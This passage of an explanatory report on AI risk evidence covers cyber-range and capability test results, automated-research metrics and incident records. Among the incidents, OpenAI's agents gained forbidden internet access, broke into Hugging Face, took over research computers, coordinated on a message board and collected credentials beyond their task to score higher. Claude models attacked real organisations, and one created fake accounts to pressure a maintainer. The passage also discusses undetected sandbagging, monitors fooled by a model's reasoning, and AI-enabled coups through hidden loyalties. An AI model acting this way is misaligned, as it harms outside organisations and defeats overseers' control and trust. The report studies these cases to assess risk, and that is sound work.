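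Each of those tasks tests a narrow skill. To test whole attacks, AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range that imitates a small, weakly defended company. AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both Astra models broke into it in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from earlier in the year, never succeeded.

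GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026). AISI had expected the range to last "for a lot longer" (quoted in Shanklin, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, 2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

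Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, so its true success rate against this network is probably above 78%. At that rate, it would succeed 12 times in a row only about one time in 20. The runs are much weaker evidence of how it would do against other networks. AISI had also switched off the model's cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and Thesis9 notes that an error in the setup gave the model a head start. A real security team might have noticed an intruder during those five hours.

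### How OpenAI reached its Critical rating

On 7 August 2026, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had Critical cyber capabilities. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra did. The system card compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on several tests:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
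|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Completing long attacks with many steps, at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Working out how a program functions without its source code, best of four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Breaking through software similar to OpenAI's own internal systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |

On the long attacks, Astra succeeded in only 59% of attempts on average. This average is more relevant than the "at least once" figure if one failed attempt would alert the victim, but less relevant if the criminal can keep trying.

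OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack a widely used web browser and an operating system, both with strong protections. They supervised it for safety but gave it no ideas. Astra found previously unknown flaws in the browser and took control of a test version after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that this version lacked some of the usual protections and asked Astra to attack the official release, which took another 12 hours. Attacking the operating system took less than 12 hours.

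The security company Irregular, which ran the first two tests in the table, was more cautious. It judged in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that attackers using the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra also solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. The difference may be partly due to the test conditions, since OpenAI let Astra search the web and run up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular kept it off the public internet.

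OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to "many" hardened systems, or to new kinds of attack on hardened targets. Two successes are weak evidence for "many", so the rating relied partly on judgement. The stricter rating was still sensible. If it was too strict, defenders faced unnecessary restrictions for a while, whereas a rating that was too lenient could have given criminals a tool for attacking browsers that millions of people use.

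### The attack on HAWK

A digital signature lets a computer check that a message or software update comes from the right sender. HAWK is an experimental signature scheme designed to withstand future quantum computers. According to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), it was developed by an international team that includes the cryptographer Léo Ducas. In July 2026, while HAWK was under review as a possible American standard, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found a way to weaken it significantly.

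The work took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026), people mainly managed the project and checked the computations, contributing little cryptographic expertise. A cost of $100,000 is high for an amateur but trivial for an intelligence agency, which might otherwise need months of work from rare specialists.

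Anthropic says in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that neither the attack on HAWK nor a second one, on a deliberately weakened version of the widely used AES cipher, affects any system in use. Reviewers expect to find weaknesses in candidate standards such as HAWK, and they had already rejected several, including one that researchers broke in about an hour on a laptop. The HAWK attack is good evidence that a model can do original research in cryptography, but it does not show that the model could break the cryptography that protects banks.

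### Why one score can mean better attack or better defence

If a hostile government had used an equally capable model to find the weakness in HAWK and kept it secret, it might have waited for others to adopt the scheme and then forged their signatures. Anthropic published the weakness, so the reviewers could consider it before others adopted the scheme.

OpenAI's access rules show how much a developer can influence who benefits from a model's cyber capabilities. With ordinary safeguards, Astra completes 2.4% of requests for a working demonstration that someone can exploit a flaw, compared with 92% in Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for approved defenders. Defenders want these demonstrations because they show which flaws are urgent. Even in Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completes only 3.5% of a broader set of advanced cyber requests, because OpenAI still blocks work outside the programme's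 purpose.

Defenders also have to fix the flaws they find. A browser maker can send a repair to most users within days, but a hospital may run old equipment that nobody can update. Suppose a program has 20 flaws, and its maker uses Astra to find and fix 18. An attacker with the same model will probably look in the same places and find little, but one with a better model needs to find only one of the remaining two. A higher score is therefore most dangerous when attackers get the model first or when repairs are slow. The test doesn't measure who gets the model first or how long repairs take.

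### The case for ranking automated research first

The argument for ranking automated research high is that better models, and the other dangers they bring, would arrive sooner, even if the research itself killed no one directly. Those models would also be better at AI research, which could speed up the next round.

Faster progress is dangerous mainly because it leaves less time to prepare. Suppose a model that could help design a new pathogen is four years away, and governments need three years to build vaccine factories and set up screening. They would be ready with a year to spare. If AI progress doubled in speed, the model would arrive in two years, a year before these defenses were ready.

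AI that speeds up dangerous research would probably speed up protective research too, and for software the two effects might roughly balance. Protection is less likely to keep pace in biology, because a vaccine factory takes time to build however quickly someone designs the vaccine, and legislatures do not pass laws faster when models improve.

A speedup that compounds from one generation of models to the next matters more than a one-time speedup. If the first generation took a year to develop and each generation shortened the next one's development by 20%, four generations would take about 35 months instead of 48, and the pace would keep rising. But new ideas may become harder to find, and if that added 25% or more to the work for each new generation, it would cancel the gain.

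### Anthropic's test for "dramatic acceleration"

Anthropic's policy counts acceleration as dramatic if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a large part of the cause. In its example, a normal year brings a ninefold gain, with computing power and efficiency each contributing a factor of three. At double speed, two years of progress would happen in one, and the gain would be 81-fold.

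An 81-fold gain in one year is hard to reach if AI speeds up only the research. If data centres take as long to build as before, computing power still grows only threefold, so efficiency must improve 27-fold (81 ÷ 3). That is three ordinary years of efficiency gains in one, since 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. If AI doubled the pace of efficiency research, the total gain would be 27-fold (3 × 9), equal to only a year and a half of ordinary progress.

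The requirement about the cause excludes a company that reaches 81-fold without any help from AI, for example by buying 27 times as much computing power in a year while its efficiency improves threefold. Anthropic also compares the new pace with the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models without much AI help, so that one lucky release does not count. The trend must also look likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

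Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and it expects its recommendations to keep changing as it learns more about AI's abilities and risks. An April revision clarified what counts as doubled progress, and this kind of wording matters more as models approach a threshold.

The definition covers a doubling that Anthropic observes or expects. Including expected doublings is important because a company that waited to observe a full year of doubled progress would make two years' worth of ordinary progress before it tightened its controls.

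### How much AI speeds up AI research

OpenAI tests models on parts of the research process. One test uses 41 real faults that arose in the company's own experiments and took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. GPT-6 Astra scored 78%, below OpenAI's indicative threshold for High. The model also did well at making programs run efficiently on the company's chips, and it beat GPT-5.6 Sol at speeding up the training of a small language model. OpenAI concluded in September that Astra had not reached High for self-improvement.

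EconoTimes reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, did reach High, while the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol stayed below it. The two Astra releases were 75 days apart, so a rating can be out of date within three months.

These tests measure what a model can do, not how much it speeds up research. If a model fixes a fault in ten minutes instead of a day, the project saves most of that day only if the fault was holding it up. To measure the speed-up directly, a company could randomly assign similar projects to teams with and without AI, as biologists did with laboratory beginners. But it would have to withhold its best tools from some of its staff for months, which a company racing its competitors has little reason to do.

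Anthropic's measure avoids this problem by tracking the pace of progress directly, but it makes the cause harder to identify. Anyone claiming that automation has doubled the pace of progress needs both task scores, which can show that AI is able to contribute, and a measure of pace, which can show that something has changed. OpenAI's High rating is evidence only that AI is able to contribute.

### Computing power, experiments and human judgement

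Sceptics argue that writing code is only part of AI research. Researchers also have to decide what to try, wait for experiments to run and work out what the results mean. Suppose half of a project's time goes on engineering, 40% on running experiments and 10% on decisions. If AI made the engineering ten times as fast, the project would take 55% as long, so research would go about 1.8 times as fast. Even if the engineering took no time, research would go only twice as fast. In Anthropic's example, efficiency research has to go three times as fast when computing power grows as usual.

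OpenAI's caveats support this argument. Its training test gives the model one chip and a small language model to work with. OpenAI says success on this test does not demonstrate the ability to design and run training at the largest scale, where an experiment can use thousands of chips and mistakes are expensive. Another test gives the model five hours and one chip to improve an existing small model.

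But AI could also reduce the time that experiments take. OpenAI points out that bugs in research code waste computing power, so a model that catches them early frees chips for other work. More efficient programs also let the same chips run more experiments. If AI halved the experiment time in the invented project and made the engineering ten times as fast, the project would take 35% as long, and research would go almost three times as fast. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether AI can save experiment time as well as labour.

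In the HAWK project, people without much cryptographic expertise got an original result, so expert knowledge was less of a bottleneck than many would have expected. The model did the mathematics, but a person repeatedly urged it to attempt harder problems and find something worth publishing, according to the typed instructions, some of which Willison (2026) reproduced from Anthropic's published records. Cryptography is also a favourable case for AI-driven research because people can often check an attack by computation, whereas testing an idea for training AI may require an expensive experiment.

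These results indicate that AI can do a large share of the engineering in AI research, but they do not show that it has doubled the pace of progress. AI's engineering ability is still enough to justify close monitoring inside AI companies, because the bottlenecks would limit the speed-up without preventing it, and even a 1.5-fold acceleration would cut three years of preparation to two.

### What capability tests can miss

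A low score may mean only that the testers didn't try hard enough. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound, because better instructions, more time or extra training could bring out abilities that its tests did not. AISI limits each model to 2.5 million tokens, or pieces of text, per task when it measures time horizons, and says the results therefore understate what the best models can do. The person who led Mythos Preview to the HAWK result complained that models tended to assume a problem was impossible and not try, so a tester who accepted the first answer would have recorded a failure.

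To reduce this problem, AISI tests models with open internet access and some safety filters turned off. But in July 2026, agents in one such test acted against real people and organisations, as AISI's *Incident Report* describes.

Tests also stop being useful when models do too well on them. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, even when OpenAI ran it at the lowest effort setting. A more capable model would get the same score. OpenAI has retired two earlier hacking tests for this reason, and AISI replaces its ranges as models solve them. After each replacement, testers have a shorter record for judging how fast models are improving.

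Contamination inflates scores when a model has seen a test's answers in its training data. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then used a different published flaw from memory. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% on it, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post. Memory probably explains part of the drop from 100% on the old version, but the newer flaws may also be harder, and the old version gave partial credit. In the new test, Astra also used two previously unknown flaws, which it could not have memorised.

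Tests can leak answers in simpler ways. In a biology test, the model had to pick out which of five proteins would work, without being told how many would. Some early versions of Astra worked out that only one would, because the testers had left the phrase "single_true" in the name of a setting. OpenAI has retired that test.

A harder problem is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently. OpenAI found cases in which Astra reasoned about how someone would grade or monitor it, and the company lists awareness of testing among the limits of its results. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers told Astra to underperform deliberately, it could do so without its monitors noticing. So monitoring a model's reasoning may not reveal whether a low score is genuine, although this result does not show that Astra underperforms on its own initiative. High scores are less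 open to this doubt, since a model cannot break into a network without the ability to do so. The successes on Zero Energy are therefore firmer evidence than Astra's failure to reach High for self-improvement.

Even an accurate score does not show that anyone will use the ability. In the ransomware model of Murray and colleagues, ten gangs without useful AI each make 200 attempts a year, and 6.4% of the attempts succeed. If AI made every attempt succeed, losses would grow about 16-fold, from $102 million to $1.6 billion a year. Any larger increase would require more attempts or more damaging ones. More attempts are plausible, because AISI's fastest run cost $50, and at that price a gang could make 2,000 attempts for $100,000. But a test on a simulated network cannot show whether the number of gangs would grow from ten to a thousand, or whether any of them would attack a power grid instead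 of a company that might pay a ransom.

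## Observed attacks, influence campaigns and accidents

Evidence of what people do with AI has to come from real events, because a gang that could buy a network attack for $50 might never do so. By December 2026, real events included an espionage campaign that AI had largely carried out, very large thefts, a wave of AI-made political advertising, and AI agents that broke into other organisations' computers during tests. Outside war, nobody had documented an AI-assisted attack that killed more than 50 people.

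### Espionage, theft and fraud

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, describes a campaign that the company detected that September and attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in for a handful of important decisions. Claude also reported some successes that had not happened, so the attackers had to check its results.

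Anthropic closed the accounts and concluded that such attacks now needed much less skill. Some security researchers complained that it had published too little technical detail for anyone else to check its findings. The 80% to 90% figure is also a poor measure of uplift, because a state with plenty of trained hackers could have attacked 30 organisations without Claude, though it would have needed more people.

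In January 2026 the Federation of American Scientists (2026) summarised a meeting of fifty experts who broadly agreed that attackers' use of AI had been "incremental, not transformative". Criminals and state groups still relied mainly on phishing, stolen passwords and known software flaws, because these methods remained effective and profitable. The meeting took place before any model had completed one of AISI's simulated company networks, so the experts' judgement may be out of date.

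Fraudsters have also used AI to make an old trick, impersonating a boss, more convincing. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call with AI-generated copies of colleagues.

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Record reported in November that the FBI blamed North Korea. According to Futurism, Binance's investigation described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post that this Binance tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

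An earlier case gives some support to Segal's view. The FBI also blamed North Korea for stealing about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025, so huge thefts of this kind were already possible. Most of the $6.3 billion would then count towards AI's marginal risk only if the thieves needed the hijacked tool to get in, which is hard to tell from outside Binance. The answer affects which controls make sense, because filtering the attackers' own AI requests does not stop them from taking over a victim's tool. Tighter limits on what the tool could access might have helped.

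The loss from the Binance theft was more than six times SB 53's threshold of $1 billion, yet the theft probably falls outside the law's definition of a catastrophe because people seem to have directed it throughout. The loss was also about 60 times the yearly loss that Murray and colleagues estimated for their ransomware scenario without AI. Counting attacks gives this theft and a small ransomware case equal weight, so such counts are a poor guide to expected harm.

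### Terrorism and other violence

Las Vegas police said that the soldier who blew up a truck outside a hotel there in January 2025 had used ChatGPT to look for information about explosives. *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) draws on interviews with former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram, who said that the group began using AI years ago and now uses it in combat as well as in its daily business. Outsiders have few other ways to learn about this use, but former members cannot easily tell how many attacks would have failed without AI.

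Juelich also describes a test by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for the US Congress. The office reported in November 2026 that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks, including mass-casualty bombings, when its investigators asked. This is evidence about the chatbots' safeguards, not about how often terrorists ask chatbots for such plans.

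A commentary in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that AI companies should give preventing conventional attacks a similar priority to preventing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that propaganda and recruitment will be among terrorists' most important uses of AI, and that the overall effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Terrorists have generally preferred cheap and reliable tools, which fits both views.

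Almost no observed events involve biological weapons, so ranking activities by number of events would put biology near the bottom, just as ranking by frequency put the hypothetical activity A last.

### Political advertising and covert campaigns

Campaigns used AI openly and on a large scale in the American midterm elections of November 2026. Nieman Lab, citing the journalism institute Poynter, reported that groups spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements, over 3,000 times as much as in 2024. The ratio is so large mainly because spending in 2024 was close to zero, at an implied $60,000 or so. About 90% of the advertisements came from groups affiliated with the Republican Party.

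Some uses of AI in political advertising were harmless. Fortune reported in October that they ranged from replacing stock footage to deepfakes, such as one of a Texas Senate candidate delivering an invented monologue. By 11 October the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, and more than 70% of them carried no disclosure of it.

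None of these figures measures an effect on voters. Campaigns would have spent much of the money on advertisements even without AI. To isolate AI's contribution, a researcher would have to compare similar voters who saw AI-made and ordinary versions. The persuasion trials don't show how well AI-made advertisements work, because they mostly tested conversations rather than one-way messages such as television advertisements.

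Covert foreign campaigns are even harder to judge. In its first report on them, in May 2024, OpenAI described five that had used its models and found no sign that its tools had meaningfully increased their audiences. Models have become much more persuasive since then. OpenAI can also report only the campaigns it catches, so its reports would omit one that reached millions of people unnoticed.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

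The most serious AI accidents of 2026 happened while developers were testing how well their models could hack. In July, OpenAI gave several models a set of hacking exercises, many of them extremely hard. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents, mostly copies of one unreleased research model, looked for the answers elsewhere. They gained unauthorized internet access and broke into Hugging Face, where they ran their own code on dozens of servers and obtained passwords, keys and a limited amount of private data.

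The agents also took full control of a group of OpenAI's own research computers. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's security alarm went off three days later, and the company connected the two events on 20 July. It could have known much sooner, because in late May, about six weeks before the break-in, one of its teams had seen forbidden internet access and an agent leaving messages for other agents. The managers who handled a related outage in early July did not realise what those signs meant.

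OpenAI traced the agents' behaviour to four patterns: cheating to score higher, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and taking on one another's goals. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises (22%), but these made up 93% of the exercises the agents discussed on an improvised message board. Many agents already had the answer they needed but kept attacking because they wrongly expected the scoring program to check how they had found it. The later stages of the attack therefore gained them no points.

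Some agents called the attack unethical and refused to join. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system, then went ahead when another agent posted a message telling it to. Others dropped their own exercises and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. This last behaviour is closest to what people fear from misaligned AI, because the agents were gathering power their task did not require.

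OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. This probably overstates how well the monitoring would catch future incidents, since OpenAI improved it using what it learned from this one. OpenAI also found that the instructions and software surrounding the public version of ChatGPT can make such behaviour over 100 times rarer.

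### Five incidents with Claude models

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The company later found a fourth. In all four, the testers had told Claude it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

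In the fifth case, AISI reported that Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

| Model | What was harmed | Who found it | Anthropic's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | One company's credentials and several hundred rows of its data | Anthropic, in its July review | Reckless; the model knew the company was real but did not check whether it had permission |
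| Mythos 5 | 15 computers that ran a malicious program, and a security company's database | Anthropic, in its July review | The most worrying of the four; reckless, with biased reasoning |
| Unreleased research model | One company's online application | Anthropic, in its July review | Biased reading of the evidence, though the model stopped once it concluded that the target was real |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Other organisations' systems | Anthropic, in August | Apparently no more severe than the others |
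| Mythos 5, in AISI's test | No harm, according to AISI | AISI | "A severe form of dishonesty" |

Anthropic changed its mind about the first three incidents. In July it considered them closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had written in their reasoning that everything they saw was a simulation. In September it said it should not have used Claude's statements to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

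Its staff had by then rerun the models from points midway through each incident, with the evidence edited. When the edits made it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 mentioned possible harm more often but behaved much the same, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 responded better, attacking much less often when there were clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model carried on attacking in most of its reruns. Its decision to stop in the real incident, which Anthropic had cited in July as a reason for cautious optimism, may therefore have been luck.

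In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But the newer models acted only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so it is difficult to know what they would do on the real internet. AISI had a related problem when it replayed its own incident. Newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 but more often said they were being tested.

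Anthropic found that its new monitors, which can block an action as it happens, would reliably have caught this behaviour. A second kind of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to classify the events as not real. A company that used only the second kind would depend on the model's own account of events to detect such behaviour.

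All these accidents happened in hacking exercises with the usual safeguards switched off, so they are weak evidence about ordinary customers' use. They are much better evidence about AI companies, a high-stakes setting, because OpenAI's agents took over computers used for AI research.

### How many incidents were there?

Comparing activities by counting their entries in incident databases is harder than it seems. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Autonomously Coordinate and Execute Cyberattacks on Hugging Face* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, shows some of the difficulties. An AI system wrote the summary from press coverage. This lets the monitor cover far more events than a small staff could, but it leaves out events that no journalist reports.

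Incident totals also depend on what counts as one incident. Anthropic's four incidents involved seven test runs, one of which affected 15 computers. A database could list the OpenAI case as one entry or as one entry per victim. A chart of incidents by type could therefore change a great deal because of the counting method, even if no new events were discovered.

The number of organisations linked to OpenAI's agents also kept growing. On 21 July, OpenAI named one outside victim. A week later it added accounts on four other services, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI says rogue AI agent attack hit other companies* (2026) reported. In September, Nolan's *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (2026) described attacks that outside researchers had found and OpenAI had not disclosed, including some on Australian government sites. By 26 September, more than 100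 organisations had received warnings, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings*.

The known number of organisations involved rose from one to over 100 in under ten weeks. Some of the increase may reflect new attacks, since the researchers found signs that agents were still active in recent weeks, but much of it probably came from searching harder. A warning from OpenAI also doesn't prove that an agent broke in. The company was still working out the scope in October, with roughly 50 petabytes of data to review, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity*.

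Anthropic's first search was also incomplete, covering 141,006 test runs but missing a set of records that contained the fourth incident, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as severe. This second search is more reassuring, although it relies on a Claude model to recognise misbehaviour by other Claude models.

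### Who decides what becomes public

Anthropic could reach only two of the organisations involved in its first three incidents, and neither had noticed anything. If Anthropic had not searched its records, or had kept the results to itself, the public might never have heard of those cases. A developer holds most of the evidence about its own models and has reason to keep embarrassing events quiet, although both developers here published accounts that made them look bad.

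Outside investigators help, within the limits that the company sets. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for the research group Redwood Research. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. Their investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, which leaves out the early signs in May and the agents' last week inside OpenAI's systems. METR's later, broader agreement with Anthropic runs for at least eight weeks and allows employees to share confidential information.

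Misuse of downloadable models is likely to be underreported compared with misuse of Claude or ChatGPT, because nobody can review the logs of a model that a criminal runs on his own computer. Detection also depends on the activity. A company that loses money to fraud usually finds out, but a failed attempt to grow a pathogen in a garage leaves no victim to report it. The observed cases are therefore good evidence that people often use AI for cyberattacks and fraud, but they do little to show that attempts to use it for biological weapons are rare.

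### Three years without a catastrophe

The absence of an AI catastrophe so far is weak evidence that AI is not very dangerous, as a short calculation shows. If a catastrophe has the same probability *p* every year, independent of other years, the chance of *n* years without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, because any higher value would make *n* years without a catastrophe even less likely.

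For a long period, the bound is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A hundred years without an event would give a bound of about 3% a year.

By December 2026, capable chatbots had been in wide use for between three and four years. With *n* = 3, the formula gives an upper bound of 3/3, or 100%, which rules out nothing. The approximation is poor for so few years, but the exact bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/3), is still a 63% chance of catastrophe per year. A fourth year without a catastrophe would lower the bound only to 53%, and it would take about 3,000 such years to bring it down to 1 in 1,000.

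The three years without a catastrophe are evidence against extreme forecasts. If the yearly probability had been 90%, the chance of three such years would have been 1 in 1,000. But, as with the century without a catastrophe in the earlier example, we can't use them to distinguish between the probabilities that determine where activity A belongs.

Even these bounds are too generous, because they assume that the danger stays constant. The lack of a catastrophe in 2023 is evidence only about the models that existed then. No model completed AISI's simulation of a small company's network until April 2026, so there is less than a year of evidence about catastrophes that depend on such an ability.

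In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) use the term "Lucretius problem" for the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience. They propose that analysts systematically write and refine catastrophic scenarios, and combine this with quantitative work. This method could cover events that no database contains, but its results depend on how well the analysts imagine them.

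Near misses can also help, since they are more common than disasters. The Hugging Face incident showed that agents can coordinate a break-in that nobody asked for; before then, the evidence for this was mostly theoretical. To estimate the probability of catastrophe from such incidents, an analyst would need to know how often they lead to something far worse, and there are no cases to base that on.

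### Predictions about a first major attack

People can also learn from events by stating in advance what they expect. In October 2026, Harvard's Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* by Casper, Kamachee, Juelich and colleagues. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and work out how it could have happened. The paper ends with nine falsifiable predictions about the first major cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack that AI makes possible.

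Casper told Pazzanese (2026), in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, that a major event is a terrorist incident that exceeds the SB 53 figures of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The Binance theft exceeded the financial threshold, but it looks like robbery rather than terrorism.

Casper thinks such an attack would probably involve biology, chemistry or hacking, the areas that companies and government institutes already watch most closely. Casper also thinks the attacker would probably use either an open-weight model, which anyone can download, or a leading closed model with poor safeguards.

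A mass-casualty bombing planned with a chatbot would count against the first expectation, unless the paper's restriction to cyber, biological and chemical attacks excludes it. Boko Haram's use of AI and the Government Accountability Office's test are reasons to take the possibility of such a bombing seriously.

The second expectation is harder to test because only an attack that used a well-protected closed model would refute it, and after an attack people will be inclined to call the safeguards poor simply because they failed. A fair test would need an outside body such as AISI to grade each model's safeguards beforehand. Both expectations also apply only if an attack takes place, so more years without one would neither confirm nor refute them. Even if both proved correct, they would not show how likely the attack had been.

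## Government and military use: cases, history and war games

Governments command armies, police forces and nuclear weapons, so a government that misuses AI, or relies on a faulty system, could do more harm than almost any terrorist. Evidence about government and military use is scarcer than evidence about hacking or persuasion, because researchers cannot run randomised experiments on coups and armed forces keep their most important uses of AI secret. The US defence department, now also known as the Department of War, has used Claude for military work since 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), but outsiders know little about what the model did.

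Control is harder too, because the government, which would normally impose it, is also the user. A health ministry can inspect a private laboratory that handles dangerous microbes. But if a defence ministry wants to use AI to watch the country's own citizens, only courts, legislators, its own staff or the company that supplies the model can restrain it. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both exempt much of this work.

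### Paperwork, surveillance and force

Most government work with AI is office work, and most of its failures are annoying rather than dangerous, but some are worse. In the late 2010s, an Australian welfare scheme known as Robodebt unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people by averaging their incomes. It used simple automation and no advanced AI. Claimants, lawyers and journalists fought the scheme, and the government eventually dropped it and repaid the money. This was possible because victims could complain in public and officials still obeyed the courts. The stakes are much higher when an AI system weakens those conditions or when nobody has time to correct a mistake.

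| Use of AI | Link to force | People who can refuse or object today | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting letters and summarising reports | None | Clerks | Usually |
| Deciding welfare claims | Weak | Caseworkers | Mostly, through appeals and refunds |
| Searching data on a whole population | Leads to arrests | Analysts and police officers | Partly |
| Choosing and attacking targets | Direct | Soldiers | No |
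| Interpreting missile warnings | Could trigger a nuclear launch | Duty officers and commanders | Not after a launch |

A system's access matters as much as its purpose. A program that only drafts letters for a ministry is low-risk. If it could also issue orders, change personnel records and read everyone's email, it could help a minister, a hacker or an employee of the supplier take control of the ministry. A misaligned model could use the same access for its own aims.

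### How a small group could seize power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out an influential version of this worry in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Davidson discusses in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). They start from the fact that nobody can rule alone. A president who wants to cancel an election needs soldiers to occupy parliament, police to arrest opponents and officials to keep collecting taxes. Any of these people can refuse, stall or warn the public.

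Advanced AI could remove this safeguard by doing the troops' work. A head of state might openly order the armed forces to replace drone crews, guards and staff officers with AI systems that would obey even illegal orders from the head of state. Each purchase could have a legitimate military reason. Once enough systems were in place, the leader would no longer need the troops' consent.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also describe hidden loyalties, which would not require control of a government. Someone with power over training at an AI company could secretly teach a model to serve them while behaving normally in tests. If that model helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on, and the company could sell those successors to unsuspecting ministries and armies. The systems might reveal their loyalty only once they were well enough placed to act together.

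The third part of the argument is that a few executives or officials could have exclusive access to the most capable AI. If automated research put one company's internal models far ahead of everyone else's, these people could use them like a huge staff of experts in hacking, strategy and weapons design. A human staff of that size would include thousands of people, some of whom would probably object or talk to a journalist. Exclusive access would also make hidden loyalties harder to find, because outsiders would have no model good enough to help look for them.

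### What past coups suggest

The history of coups supports the claim that refusal matters. In March 1920 right-wing troops occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor. Officials ignored his orders, workers went on a general strike, and the coup collapsed within days. The plotters in Moscow in August 1991 included the Soviet defence minister and the head of the KGB, but elite troops did not storm the Russian parliament building, and the attempt failed on its third day. When President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law in December 2024, many soldiers at the National Assembly were reluctant to use force. Lawmakers got inside and voted against the decree within hours.

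Replacing people who might refuse orders with AI systems could make a coup much more likely to succeed. As a simple model, suppose a coup needs ten military units to obey, and each independently has an 80% chance of doing so. The chance that all ten obey is about 11% (0.8¹⁰). Replacing five of the units with AI systems that are certain to obey raises it to 33% (0.8⁵), and replacing eight raises it to 64% (0.8²).

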